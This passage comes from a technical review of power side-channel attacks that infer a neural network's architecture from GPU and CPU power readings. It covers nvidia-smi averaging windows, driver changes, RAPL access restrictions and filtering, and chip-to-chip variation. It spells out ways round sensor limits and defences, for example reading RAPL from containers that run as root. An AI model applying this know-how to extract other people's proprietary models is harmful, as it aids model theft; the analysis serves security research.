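A network's power draw also depends on the numbers it processes. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied large matrices on an NVIDIA A100. The GPU drew about 239 W when every number within a matrix was the same and about 398 W, or 67% more, when the numbers were random, for the same number of operations. The random case also ran about 4% slower, possibly because the GPU was close to its 400 W limit. The difference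 was smaller on an AMD server processor, which drew 158 W with identical numbers and 188 W with random ones.

Those inputs were extreme, and ordinary images probably cause much less variation. But power also varies with inputs other than constant matrices. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites experiments by Gregersen and colleagues (2024) in which changing the distribution, placement and sparsity of the values produced power differences of nearly 40%. By comparison, all ten networks in the earlier RTX 2060 experiment were within about 2.5 W of each other. Running time hardly changed in Gregersen and colleagues' main experiments, so it may sometimes be a more reliable clue than power.

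The attacker can avoid most of this problem by sending the same images to the profiling device and the target device. An attacker who can only observe the target processing other people's images cannot do this. Averaging over many of those images helps if they vary randomly, but it does not remove the systematic error that arises if they differ consistently from the training images, as medical scans differ from holiday photographs.

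### Badly aligned traces

Averaging repeated traces works only if the same event occurs at the same point in each one. Suppose a layer boundary produces a dip in power that lasts 1 millisecond, but the recordings start at random times spread over 10 milliseconds. At any given point, only about one trace in ten contains the dip, so the dip in the average trace is a tenth as deep and about ten times as wide. Recording more traces reduces the noise in the average but does not narrow the dip.

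Horvath and colleagues had trouble aligning the electromagnetic traces in *BarraCUDA* because the GPU's clock was unstable. Shifting a whole trace could align it at one point but not everywhere. They tried elastic alignment, which stretches and compresses parts of each trace until the patterns match, but it took a lot of computation and weakened the leakage they were looking for. They therefore used it only to find the relevant moments, then aligned each one separately in the raw traces. On one of their two devices, recording took ten days and alignment took another one to two.

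Misalignment weakens the attack less when the attacker reduces each trace to statistics such as its mean or variance, because these do not depend on the order of the readings.

### From two networks to many

An attacker needs more information from each trace when there are more candidate networks. Identifying one of M equally likely networks takes log₂ M bits, which is 1 bit for 2 networks and 6 bits for 64. Let I be the information in a trace, meaning the average number of bits by which it reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the network. An average of log₂ M − I bits of uncertainty then remains.

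Fano's inequality converts this remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. Suppose that the attacker has made a guess and a helper wants to reveal the correct network. The helper first says whether the guess was right, which takes at most 1 bit. If it was wrong, the helper names the correct network, which takes at most log₂ M bits but is necessary only in the fraction P(error) of cases. Together these messages must cover all the remaining uncertainty:

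log₂ M − I ≤ 1 + P(error) · log₂ M

Rearranging gives

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ M

With 64 candidates and 3 bits of information, any classifier has an error rate of at least 1 − 4/6, or one third, however much training data it has. The bound is loose, though. It falls to zero at 5 bits, and with only two candidates it is never above zero, so the Q formula is more useful for two candidates.

The inequality also helps to show how little an attacker gains from average power alone. Suppose that the average power of the 64 networks has a standard deviation of 2 W and the noise again has one of 10 W, so the SNR is still 0.04. If the noise is normally distributed, the average of n independent readings contains at most

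½ · log₂(1 + n · SNR)

bits. It takes at least 1,575 readings to reach 3 bits, and at least 25,575 to reach the 5 bits at which Fano's bound no longer guarantees any errors. Once n is large, doubling the number of readings adds only about half a bit. The order and length of the layers can add information much faster, because each part of the trace tells the attacker something new. This is probably one reason why DeepTheft could tell apart so many more architectures than the attacks that relied on summary statistics.

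### Why the information in a trace is hard to estimate

Calculating the mutual information I directly would require the probability of every possible trace for every network. A trace of 1,000 readings, each with ten possible values, can take 10¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, whereas Gao and colleagues recorded 55,760 traces. Simple estimates from so few traces tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like information.

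A classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on I. Fano's inequality implies that I is at least (1 − P(error)) · log₂ M − 1. Arefin and Serwadda's earlier attack identified 64.17% of traces correctly among 32 variants. If the variants were equally common in the test, each trace contained on average at least 2.2 bits about which variant was running. The traces may have contained much more information that the classifier did not use. The amount a classifier misses can be large, since the one Gao and colleagues designed made far fewer mistakes than an LSTM on the same traces. To prove that an attack must fail, a defender would need an upper bound on I, which a poor score from one classifier does not provide.

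Both formulas also simplify the attacker's situation. The Q formula requires normally distributed, independent errors of the same size for both networks, and a constant average power for each. Real noise often comes in bursts, for example when another program starts. Fano's inequality, as written here, requires equally likely candidates and a list that includes the correct network. In practice, some architectures are far more popular than others, which makes guessing easier, but the target may run a network that is not on the list.

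Fano's inequality sets a minimum error rate for any classifier, but an attacker's classifier may make far more errors. In the example with the 10 W shift, the attack fails because its threshold comes from a different machine. The traces contain as much information as before, since network B still draws 4 W more than network A, and an attacker who knew the shift could move the threshold to 212 W.

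## How faithful are built-in power sensors, and what does a driver update change?

An attacker who cannot attach equipment to the target has to rely on its built-in sensors. Manufacturers include these sensors mainly to keep chips within their power limits, which does not require the speed or precision of an oscilloscope. A reading may be off by several percent, cover hundreds of layers at once, or leave out most of the time the network was running.

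Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested nvidia-smi on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, covering over 25 models and 12 generations of GPU designs, from Fermi to Hopper. Earlier studies had each covered a few models. Since the Kepler generation, most NVIDIA cards have measured their power with shunt resistors, as in the laboratory setups described earlier. Some older and cheaper cards only estimate it from the activity of different parts of the chip.

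Yang and colleagues wrote a program that alternates between sleeping and running a long chain of multiplications and additions, so the card's power switches between a low and a high level in a square wave. They could set the length of each phase and adjust the height of the wave by using more or fewer of the GPU's processing units. For the 20 or so cards they could physically reach, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the card and took 5,000 readings a second. They tested the other cards remotely, using the known timing of the square wave as the reference.

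### Errors in the size of a reading

Yang and colleagues found that the error in nvidia-smi's readings grows with power, whereas NVIDIA's documentation at the time gave a fixed accuracy of ±5 W. They held an RTX 3090 at seven levels between idle and full power and compared nvidia-smi with the external meter. The nvidia-smi readings rose almost perfectly linearly with the meter's, but the slope was not 1. On most cards the error was within about ±5%, which is up to 35 W on an H100 drawing its maximum of 700 W.

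The sensor error probably comes from the shunt resistor. If its resistance is 5% higher than its rated value, the voltage across it is also 5% higher, and the card reports 5% too much current. The error varied from card to card with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, so an attacker cannot infer its size from the card's model.

The external meter has errors too. Its current readings are accurate to within 0.5 A, or 6 W at 12 volts, and it does not measure one of the motherboard's supply lines, which can carry up to 10 W. These errors could shift the results for all the cards in the same direction, so the differences between cards are better established than the average error.

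A proportional error does little harm to an attack that stays on one card, because a network that draws more power still gets a higher reading. It matters when the classifier moves to another card, because the difference between the two sensors is systematic and averaging does not remove it. Two cards with opposite errors of 5% could differ by 20 W, twice the shift in the earlier example. For the ten networks that Arefin and Serwadda ran on the RTX 2060, a sensor that read 5% too high would add 1.25 W to the reading for a 25 W network, which is half of the range across all ten.

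Because the error is nearly linear, Yang and colleagues could remove almost all of it by correcting each card's slope and offset against the meter. An attacker without a meter might instead run the same test program on both machines, at idle and at full power, and scale the target's readings to match. This would correct for sensor error and for real differences in the two chips' power use, as long as those differences are also close to linear. Yang and colleagues did not test this method.

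### Update periods and averaging windows

An attacker who queries nvidia-smi every few milliseconds will get mostly repeated readings. Yang and colleagues ran a rapidly changing load and timed how long each reported value stayed the same. The median was 20 ms on a V100 and 101 ms on an A100, both data-centre GPUs.

Given this finding, the 100 readings a second that Arefin and Serwadda recorded with GPU-Z may not all have been new measurements. Their RTX 2060 is a Turing card, and Turing cards updated nvidia-smi about every 100 ms. If GPU-Z gets its values from the same source, about nine out of ten readings were copies of the previous one, and the attack had only about ten new measurements a second.

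The sensor may also average power over a window that differs in length from its update period. To measure this window, Yang and colleagues set the square wave to repeat once per update period. If each reading covers the whole period, it includes one high phase and one low phase, so the readings should stay flat at the midpoint. The readings stayed flat on the RTX 3090 but swung up and down on the A100, so each A100 reading covered only part of the period.

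They then simulated a sensor with an adjustable window and searched for the window length that best reproduced the recorded readings. Over 192 runs on each card, the best-fitting lengths clustered around 100 ms in every 100 on the RTX 3090, 25 ms in every 100 on the A100, and 10 ms in every 20 on the older GTX 1080 Ti. The H100's instant reading, an option in newer drivers, also covers 25 ms in every 100. GPU activity during the other 75 ms does not affect these readings.

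In one demonstration, an A100 ran the same workload four times in 325 ms, and the power readings from nvidia-smi ranged from 80 W to 200 W. The sensor's cycle starts when the machine boots, and users cannot shift it or synchronise their programs with it.

### A 20-millisecond inference

Suppose a GPU draws 60 W when idle and an average of 260 W while a network classifies one image in 20 ms. The network has 40 layers, each taking 0.5 ms.

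On an A100, the chance that a single run at a random time falls entirely outside the averaging window is 55%. The sensor then reports 60 W, as if nothing had happened. There is a 40% chance that part of the run falls inside the window, and a 5% chance that all of it does. In that last case the reading is

(20 · 260 + 5 · 60) / 25 = 220 W

If only half of the run falls inside the sensor's averaging window, the reading is 140 W. The same network processing the same image can therefore produce any reading from 60 to 220 W, depending only on when the run starts.

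Even with the best timing, the reading combines all 40 layers into one number. Raising one layer's power by 50 W raises the reading by 50 · 0.5 / 25, or 1 W. The increase is the same wherever the layer comes in the network, so the reading doesn't reveal the order of the layers, and many different networks would give the same reading.

The table compares the sensor settings that Yang and colleagues found. The third column gives the highest reading from the 20 ms run, which varies with when the run starts. The fourth gives the effect of adding 50 W to one layer that falls within a single window. The last gives how long a layer must run to guarantee a reading that covers only that layer. This is the update period plus the window, because a layer may start just after one window opens, and then only the next window can fall entirely within it.

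| Example | Window | Highest reading | Effect of one layer | Layer length for one clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 10 ms in every 20 | 160 to 260 W | 2.5 W | 30 ms |
| A100 | 25 ms in every 100 | 60 to 220 W | 1 W | 125 ms |
| RTX 3090, instant | 100 ms in every 100 | 80 to 100 W | 0.25 W | 200 ms |
| RTX 3090, average | Last 1,000 ms, updated every 100 | 64 W | 0.025 W | 1,100 ms |

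Larger batches help, as they did for Maia and for Gao. If running time grew in proportion to batch size, a batch of 250 images would make each layer run for 125 ms, long enough for a clean reading on an A100. The number of images needed is probably higher, because a single image often leaves much of a GPU idle, so a small batch takes little extra time. Energy-efficiency researchers have also had to lengthen their GPU programs, by several orders of magnitude, to collect enough readings, according to *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes a faster external meter.

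Running the same image many times in a row gives a more stable average but does not separate the layers. On an A100, that average can also be wrong. If each run takes exactly 20 ms, five runs fill one update period, so every window begins at the same point in the network and counts the same 5 ms twice.

Yang and colleagues had this problem when they measured energy. For a load that repeated every 100 ms, the standard deviation of the error reached 30%. It fell below 5% when they inserted 25 ms pauses, which moved different parts of the load into the window. They also measured nine real programs, including the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. The average energy error was 39.27% when they measured a single run, and 4.89% when they repeated the programs, added the pauses, discarded the earliest readings and corrected for the sensor's delay. The remaining error was about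 the size of each card's proportional error.

Repetition can therefore give an attacker a good estimate of average power. In principle, the attacker could also use timed pauses to move the window along the network in small steps, and the changes between readings would give some information about its layers. But in the A100 example, if the layer entering the window draws 50 W more than the one leaving it, the reading changes by only about 1 W. The attacker would also have to work out when the window opens.

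### What a driver update changes

The operating system controls the GPU through software called a driver, which comes with nvidia-smi. Yang and colleagues found that before driver version 530, the default power reading on most Ampere cards, and on the newer Ada cards, was an average over the past second. Version 530 shortened that to 100 ms. Later versions went back to one second and offered the 100 ms reading as a separate "instant" option.

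The A100 is an Ampere GPU but kept its 25 ms window throughout. On the H100, newer drivers report a one-second average by default. Yang and colleagues say that drivers released after 30 March 2023 have the new options, but *PowerSensor3* dates version 530 to May 2023, so the version number is a safer guide than the date.

Changing the averaging window can alter a trace a lot even when the GPU is doing exactly the same work. For example, a network might draw 300 W for 200 ms while it classifies a batch, then 100 W for 200 ms while it waits for the next one. With a 100 ms window, the readings range from 100 to 300 W. With a one-second window, they stay between 180 and 220 W. The average is 200 W in both cases, so a classifier that uses only the average over a long run would barely be affected, but one that uses the variance or the highest reading would receive numbers unlike any in its training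 data.

An attacker who knows about the change can avoid most of its effect on the attack. The nvidia-smi tool reports the driver version as well as power, so the attacker can check the version and profile their own GPU with the same one. If the target provides 100 ms readings and the classifier expects one-second averages, the attacker can average ten consecutive readings. Recovering 100 ms readings from one-second averages is harder, because the attacker would have to work out each new value from a small change in the average, which magnifies any error tenfold.

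This line of work has not measured how a driver update affects identification accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested the sensor readings, not attacks that use them, and none of the attack experiments described above reports a comparison before and after an update. The two experiments by Arefin and Serwadda can't show the effect of version 530, because they used Turing cards, whose window stayed at 100 ms after the change. An update could also bring new software libraries that change the computation, and a comparison of two drivers would need to separate that effect from the change in the sensor reading.

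Faults are also possible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user of driver 555 reported that an idle GPU's energy counter did not seem to agree with its power readings. The post does not show whether the driver, the card or the user's program caused the apparent mismatch.

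### Newer GPUs and current documentation

NVIDIA's 2026 manual for nvidia-smi still lists a one-second average and an instantaneous reading. The average is available on Ampere and newer GPUs except those with the GA100 chip, used in the A100, which agrees with the tests by Yang and colleagues. The manual describes the instantaneous reading only as the "last measured power draw". It doesn't state how long the measurement lasts, and it no longer gives the plus or minus 5 W figure beside the reading. The manual also warns that the tool's output may change between versions, and recommends the underlying library, NVML, for programs that need to keep working.

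The documentation for PyTorch, a neural-network library, can be misleading. Its *torch.cuda.power_draw* function returns the nvidia-smi reading, and according to the documentation, each sample period may be between a sixth of a second and one second. Yang and colleagues measured shorter windows of 10, 25 and 100 ms.

The newest product they tested was the GH200, which combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU. Its one-second average covered the GPU alone, but its instant reading also responded to work on the CPU. An attacker who used the instant reading could mistake another program on the CPU for part of the network. The gaps in measurement were also larger, with readings covering only 20 ms in every 100 for the GPU and 10 ms for the CPU.

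NVIDIA's manual now lists readings for the whole module separately from those for the GPU, which may make this mistake less likely. It also lists separate readings for GPU memory on products that support them. These could help attackers, since a separate memory counter slightly helped the DeepTheft attack.

Yang and colleagues tested sensors on GPU generations up to Hopper, but not on the later Blackwell generation. *PowerSensor3* states that instant readings on NVIDIA GPUs update about ten times a second, but it cites earlier research for this figure.

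The current manual also describes power smoothing, which reduces power swings in large data centres. An administrator can set a minimum power level and limit how quickly power rises and falls. With a maximum of 1,000 W and a minimum of 50%, the module would not drop below 500 W while the feature was active. This changes the actual power draw, so it affects readings from an external meter as well as those from nvidia-smi. It would probably hide some of the dips that attackers use to find the boundaries between layers, although NVIDIA presents it as a way to manage electricity, not as a defence.

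### What RAPL measures

RAPL gives an attacker on a CPU much more detailed information than nvidia-smi gives on a GPU. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring* (2026) describes it as a set of counters that record the total energy used by different parts of an Intel processor. One covers the whole processor package, another covers its cores, and there may be others for memory and for nearby components such as built-in graphics. The counters update about once a millisecond.

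A program calculates average power by subtracting one counter value from a later one and dividing by the time between them. For example, an increase of 0.06 J in 1 ms means 60 W. The counter adds up energy continuously, so it leaves no gaps like those on the A100. By the reasoning in the table, a layer has to last only about 2 ms to guarantee one clean reading. Layers of 0.5 ms would still blend together, but the layers in DeepTheft's traces lasted about a second on average.

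Reading a RAPL counter returns the latest stored value and does not trigger an update, according to Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*. A program that reads the counter once a millisecond may therefore record no change one time and two updates' worth of energy the next. At a steady 60 W, it would calculate 0 W and then 120 W. Raffin and Trystram (2024), in *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption*, found mistakes in existing RAPL tools and wrote new versions with more accurate timing. An attacker who uses a poor tool may be adding noise that does not come from the hardware.

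On Intel's processors, the voltage regulator measures most of the energy that RAPL reports, and the processor estimates the rest for components without a monitor. Intel says that the reported energy typically varies by about 5% to 10% at high power, depending on the circuit board's design and how the computer's maker calibrated the monitor. Readings from two computers with the same processor but different boards could therefore differ by as much as readings from two NVIDIA cards.

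AMD's version of RAPL may rely more on estimates. *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) compared RAPL readings with the whole computer's power draw. The relationship between the two depended on the test program, much as it did on Intel processors before the Haswell generation. A single curve would have fit all the programs if RAPL had measured every component whose power changes with the workload. RAPL did not fully capture the energy of memory accesses, and there was no separate memory counter.

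A power estimate with consistent errors can still be used to identify a network, because the classifier is trained on readings with the same errors. The missing memory counter may be a bigger problem for DeepTheft. The attack lost little accuracy without that counter on an Intel processor, but it could perform differently with AMD's estimates.

### Restrictions after PLATYPUS

Until the PLATYPUS attacks were published in 2020, any user logged into a Linux computer could read RAPL by default. The University of Birmingham's *PLATYPUS reveals new vulnerabilities discovered in Intel processors* says the attacks could affect desktops, laptops and cloud servers with Intel and AMD processors. The attacks could distinguish the instructions a processor was running, and some properties of the data, from changes in its reported energy. They tracked these changes up to 20,000 times a second, so the usual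 figure of one update per millisecond may not apply to every counter on every processor.

Linux developers responded by allowing only the administrator account, root, to read the RAPL files, starting with version 5.10. Intel also advises companies that rent out virtual machines to consider withholding the counters from untrusted customers. The Linux change did not fully protect containers, because programs inside a container often run as root. DeepTheft exploited such access. Docker, a widely used container program, began blocking the RAPL files by default in October 2023.

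On an up-to-date server with default settings, an ordinary program or a Docker container should no longer be able to read RAPL. DeepTheft's high score therefore shows what is possible with RAPL access, but to get that access today, an attacker would need an older system, a careless configuration or administrator rights. NVIDIA's power readings were easier to get when Yang and colleagues tested them, because nvidia-smi did not require administrator rights.

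Intel needed another defence for its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protect a program's data even from the computer's administrator. An administrator can still read RAPL, so Intel's processors now filter the reported energy when SGX is on. System software can also turn on the filter without SGX, and the filter then stays on until the next restart. Intel has changed the filtering method twice.

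| Year of update | What the filter does | Difference from unfiltered readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Replaces the measurement with an estimate based on processor activity | 0% to 50% over 1 second |
| 2021 | Adds random noise and changes the reporting frequency | Usually a standard deviation below 2% over 1 second, and 5% to 15% over 100 ms |
| 2024 | Increases the noise with the processor's power, on server models from Cooper Lake onwards | Not stated |

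Intel delivers these changes as microcode, low-level software that the processor loads when it starts. Like a GPU driver update, a microcode update can therefore change the readings even when the network and the hardware stay the same. The filter also affects people with no interest in attacks. In *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering*, Tarara complains that the response to PLATYPUS has weakened a tool that developers widely use to measure the energy consumption of software.

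The 2021 filter is probably most damaging to attacks that need short readings. If the noise is independent between milliseconds, an error of 5% to 15% over 100 ms implies an error of 50% to 150% in each 1 ms reading. Layers that last only one or two readings would then be very hard to find in a single trace, though a layer that lasts a second would still be easy to see. Intel's figures do not cover intervals shorter than 100 ms.

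Repeated measurements may also weaken the filter's protection. Intel gives an example in which a program uses 169 J with one set of data and 171 J with another, and the filter reports anything from 165 to 185 J in both cases. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 20 J and the averages still differ by 2 J. The standard deviation is then about 5.8 J, and by the formula for two networks, an attacker needs about 140 runs to reach an error rate of 2%. If the filter makes the two averages exactly equal, no number of runs will help. Intel says filtering largely reduces the correlation between data and reported energy, so some difference may remain. The energy use of two networks may also differ by far more than 2 J in 170, so a filter that hides small effects of data may do much less to hide an architecture.

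The filter also leaves some other signals unchanged. Intel's processors still use the unfiltered energy values to manage their power limits and clock frequency, so the clock frequency still responds to the workload. Filtering RAPL would probably not have stopped the version of DeepTheft that used clock frequency instead of power.

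## Do two chips of the same model give the same trace?

Even with perfect sensors, two GPUs of the same model would give slightly different traces, because no two chips are exactly alike. The transistors on one chip may be a little shorter or thinner than those on another. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), which reviews earlier measurements, such differences change a chip's leakage current and the clock speed it can reach. Manufacturers test finished chips and sort them into grades, but each grade still covers a range. *PAL* (2024), which presents a way of assigning jobs to GPUs, lists this sorting among the causes of variation. Some newer GPUs, such as AMD's MI300X, consist of several smaller chips, and *PACER* (2026) lists differences among these smaller chips as another cause.

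Other differences come from outside the chip. One card may have a less efficient voltage regulator than another, or sit in a hotter part of the rack. Transistors also wear with use and dust collects in heat sinks, so two cards that matched when new can give different traces as they age. The measurements below do not separate ageing from the other causes.

### How a difference in voltage becomes a difference in time

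Suppose one GPU needs 4% more voltage than another to run at the same clock speed. Dynamic power grows with the square of the voltage, so the first GPU draws about 8% more dynamic power (1.04² ≈ 1.08). If both GPUs are well below their power limits, they finish at the same time, and the first GPU's trace is up to 8% higher.

At the power limit, the two GPUs differ in speed rather than power. Suppose the first GPU just reaches its limit of 300 W at 1,440 MHz. The second would exceed 300 W at that speed, so its governor, the mechanism that sets the clock, slows it down until it draws 300 W. If we ignore static power and keep the voltage fixed, the clock has to fall to 1,440 / 1.04², or about 1,331 MHz, and heavy arithmetic takes about 8% longer than on the first GPU. In practice, the governor usually lowers the voltage too, which saves more power, so the second GPU would lose less speed.

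Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) measured a similar pair in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*. Two NVIDIA V100s ran the same matrix multiplication, and each clock dropped when the power passed 300 W. One GPU settled at a median of 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. Both averaged 44 °C and nearly the same power, but their run times differed by 8%.

### Measurements on thousands of GPUs

The pair came from an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues tested more than 90% of the GPUs in five clusters. They measured spread as the distance between the whiskers of a box plot, divided by the median. The whiskers leave out extreme values but would cover 99.3% of a normal distribution. The table gives the results for the matrix multiplication.

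| Cluster | GPU | GPUs in cluster | Cooling | Spread in run time | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | NVIDIA V100 | 27,648 | Water | 8% | Mostly 295 to 300 W, some as low as 255 W |
| Longhorn | NVIDIA V100 | 416 | Air | 9% | Some as low as 250 W |
| Vortex | NVIDIA V100 | 216 | Water | 9% | All within 5 W of 300 W |
| Frontera | NVIDIA RTX 5000 | 360 | Mineral oil | 5% | Almost all within 5 W of 230 W |
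| Corona | AMD MI60 | 328 | Air | 7% | Spread of 2%, with one outlier at 165 W |

Power varies so little on most of the NVIDIA GPUs because the multiplication ran them at their power limits of 300 W for the V100 and 230 W for the RTX 5000. The spread in run time also leaves out the worst GPUs, which took up to 1.5 times as long as the median. Some of these may have been faulty or badly cooled. On Frontera, two GPUs drew 59 W less than the median, and the operators checked the pump that stirs the cooling oil because of the results.

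Programs that stayed below the power limit showed the opposite pattern. On Longhorn, a molecular simulation and a graph-analysis program both spent most of their time on memory accesses, and nearly all the GPUs ran them at the maximum clock speed. Run times differed by only about 1%, but the spread in power was 20% to 22%.

Neural networks varied in both run time and power. When Sinha and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on one GPU at a time, run time had a spread of 14% and power 24%, even though every GPU ran at its maximum clock speed. With training across four GPUs, the spreads were 22% and 104%. BERT, also on four GPUs, had spreads of about 8% and 87%. The single-GPU figures are a better guide to these attacks, because in a group of four the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest. The readings came from the cards' own sensors, so sensor error probably accounts for part of the spread in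 power.

A spread of 24% is large compared with the differences between many networks. If the power is normally distributed, this spread corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.4% across GPUs. The difference in power between a randomly chosen profiling device and a randomly chosen target has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 6.3%, which is 12.6 W for a network that draws 200 W. The earlier formula, Q(Δ/2τ), then gives an error rate of at least 44% for an attacker who uses average power to distinguish two networks 4 W apart, however many readings they take.

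Run time is a better clue. The same calculation with the 14% spread gives an error rate of at least 9% for two networks whose run times differ by 10%. If one network takes twice as long as the other, differences between GPUs of the same model hardly matter.

Averaging over several days does not remove the differences between GPUs, because slow GPUs stay slow. When Sinha and colleagues repeated the multiplication on the same GPU, the run time typically varied by 0.44% on Longhorn and 0.12% on Summit, but by 6.06% on the AMD cluster. Eight of the ten slowest GPUs in the multiplication test on Longhorn were also outliers when running ResNet-50.

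Comparing only GPUs at the same temperature does not help much either. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures but not the range of run times. On Vortex, the correlation between run time and temperature was 0.04, compared with −0.98 between run time and clock speed.

Newer GPUs of the same model still vary. *PRISM* (2025) describes measurements on more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs in production clusters, from the V100 to the H200. During matrix multiplications, A100s differed by 500 MHz in clock speed and 140 W in power. These are probably the extremes, but 140 W is over a third of an A100's 400 W limit. *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement* (2025) reports that four A100s in one machine also differed in how quickly they changed clock speed, which could alter the shape of a trace at the boundary between layers.

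*GEM* (2026) covers language models on NVIDIA L40, AMD MI300X and Amazon Trainium chips. Differences between GPUs in the same machine grew with batch size, because larger batches use more power and bring each GPU closer to its thermal limit. The same GPUs were fastest and slowest at every batch size. This is a problem for attackers who rely on large batches, because the profiling device may resemble the target less as batch size grows.

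CPUs vary too. According to *ClusterBench*, Inadomi and others studied about two thousand processor and memory modules and attributed the differences to manufacturing. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work which found that power management changed the performance of identical CPU models by up to 20%.

### Attacking a second copy in cryptography

Cryptographers have measured how much worse a profiled attack performs on another copy of the same chip, mostly using small microcontrollers that run AES, a widely used cipher. The attacker trains a classifier to predict a value that depends on one byte of the secret key, then combines its predictions from several traces until one of the 256 possible bytes is clearly the most likely.

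In *Mind the Portability*, Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020) measured the power of four copies of an 8-bit microcontroller through a resistor. When they trained and attacked on the same device, their best classifiers needed about three traces, even if the key had changed. They needed seven or more on a different device with the same key, and just over 60 when both the device and the key were different, as in a real attack.

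Bhasin and colleagues chose an old chip with large transistors because it would vary little between copies, so the loss might be greater on modern chips. They also mention that an attack by Kim and others on a wireless keyboard succeeded every time on the keyboard used for training but only 28% of the time on another.

Part of the problem was that the classifiers learned the peculiarities of one device. Researchers usually hold back some traces from training and use them to check progress. When Bhasin and colleagues took these validation traces from the training device, accuracy kept rising as training continued, but it hardly improved when the traces came from another device. A researcher with only one device would therefore not see that the attack was barely improving on others.

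Training on several devices can recover much of the loss. Bhasin and colleagues took equal numbers of traces from two devices for both training and validation, then attacked a third. In two of three experiments, the attack worked about as well as on a single device, needing roughly two traces instead of more than 20. The improvement was smaller in the third experiment. Using one device for training and another only for validation was less reliable and sometimes made the attack worse.

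In *X-DeepSCA*, Das, Golder and colleagues (2019) tried to identify a key byte from one power trace. A classifier trained on one microcontroller was right about 80% of the time on other copies of the same chip, compared with 0.4% for guessing. Training on four devices raised this to about 99%, and collecting five times as many traces from them raised it above 99.9%.

The earlier test used eight devices, all from one production batch. Golder, Das and colleagues (2019) called its result very optimistic for this reason in *Practical Approaches Toward Deep-Learning-Based Cross-Device Power Side-Channel Attack*, and repeated the test on 30 devices from two batches. Even when the attack was trained on four devices, its accuracy fell to about 8% on some of the others. The worst cases included devices from both the training batch and the other batch.

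Golder and colleagues preprocessed the traces with principal component analysis, which replaces the readings in each trace with weighted sums, ordered by how much they vary across the traces. Together with training on several devices, this raised the attack's accuracy to at least 89% on every device and 99.43% on average, so the differences between copies had evidently not destroyed the information about the key.

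Grootjen (2024), in *The more, the merrier?*, tested 15 copies of a newer, 32-bit microcontroller and found that a classifier trained on 50,000 traces from one device worked almost as well on the other 14. The two devices whose traces differed most from the training device's were among the hardest to attack. The conditions were favourable because the signal in the original traces was much stronger than the noise. The devices may also all have used the same key, which Bhasin and colleagues found to be the easier case.

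Grootjen also tried to adapt the classifier to each target by retraining its last layer on 9,000 traces from that device. This didn't help on clean traces, where the original classifier already worked, and it made the attack worse on traces with added noise. Grootjen suggests that the retraining may have been too short or adjusted the wrong layer, so the result does not rule out that other ways of retraining might work. In a real attack on a cipher, the attacker would need to know the secret key already to label those 9,000 traces.

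### Would a neural network be easier to recognise?

Recovering an encryption key depends on very small differences between power traces. Das and colleagues found that the traces of two microcontrollers doing the same calculation differed more, on average, than the traces of one microcontroller using two different key bytes. The traces of different neural network architectures can differ far more. In the small network described at the start, the second convolution takes nearly three times as long as the first, whereas the run times of identical GPUs usually differ by 5% to 14%.

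The layers should run in the same order on every chip of the same model, and their relative lengths should change only slightly. Suppose a network spends 80 ms on convolutions and 20 ms on layers limited mostly by memory speed. On a GPU with an 8% slower clock, the convolutions might take 8% longer, or 86.4 ms, while the memory-bound layers take about the same time. The convolutions' share of the total would rise only from 80% to 81.2%.

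DeepTheft also tolerates some error because it rounds kernel counts to powers of two. If a slower chip of the same model made every estimate of a layer's computation 14% too high, rounding would still recover kernel counts that are powers of two, as long as the attack's other errors were small.

But there are also reasons to expect less accurate identification. The cipher experiments ran on simple chips with a steady clock, so traces from different copies stayed aligned. If a GPU runs 8% slower, an event 1,000 readings into the trace arrives about 80 readings late. A classifier that expects each event at a fixed position could fail even though a person would see the same pattern. Golder and colleagues corrected misalignments of up to 50 readings by stretching parts of each trace to match a reference. A similar method might work on GPUs, but it could also erase useful differences in how long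 layers take to run.

Repeating the measurement also helps less with identification than with key recovery. In key recovery, each trace can involve different input data, so the classifier's mistakes vary and the correct key byte can emerge after 60 traces even if most of the individual predictions are wrong. But a GPU that draws 6% more power than the profiling device will tend to do so every time it runs the network. Changing the batch size or the images might make the mistakes vary somewhat.

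The single-device identification scores do not show which of these effects is stronger. Attacks that rely on the order and relative length of layers will probably lose less accuracy on a second chip than attacks that rely on average power. The range in power across Arefin and Serwadda's ten networks was less than half the spread that Sinha and colleagues found among GPUs training a single network.

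An attacker could train on several copies of the GPU, as cryptographers do with microcontrollers. *Ablation Analysis for Multi-Device Deep Learning-Based Physical Side-Channel Analysis* (Wu, Won and colleagues, 2024) notes that several devices can be hard to obtain. Data-centre GPUs also cost far more than microcontrollers. Renting them is cheaper, but only works if the attacker can measure power on the rented machines. The choice of copies may also matter. *EM-X-DL* (Danial, Das and colleagues) presents an algorithm for selecting the training devices in electromagnetic attacks on AES.

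An attacker with only one device could imitate others by randomly stretching the training traces and scaling their power up or down. Bhasin and colleagues suggest the simpler method of adding noise to the traces. Such changes would make the classifier rely less on average power, so it might confuse networks that differ mainly in average power.

Attackers who can run their own networks on the target machine can avoid the problem of differences between chips by recording labelled traces there, which makes the profiling device and the target device the same chip. The attacker in DeepTheft has a container on the victim's server, so this may be possible whenever the container has enough computing time. Differences between chips matter more to someone who attaches a shunt or a probe to a locked product and cannot load other networks onto it.

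## Does an attack trained on one GPU or CPU model work on another?

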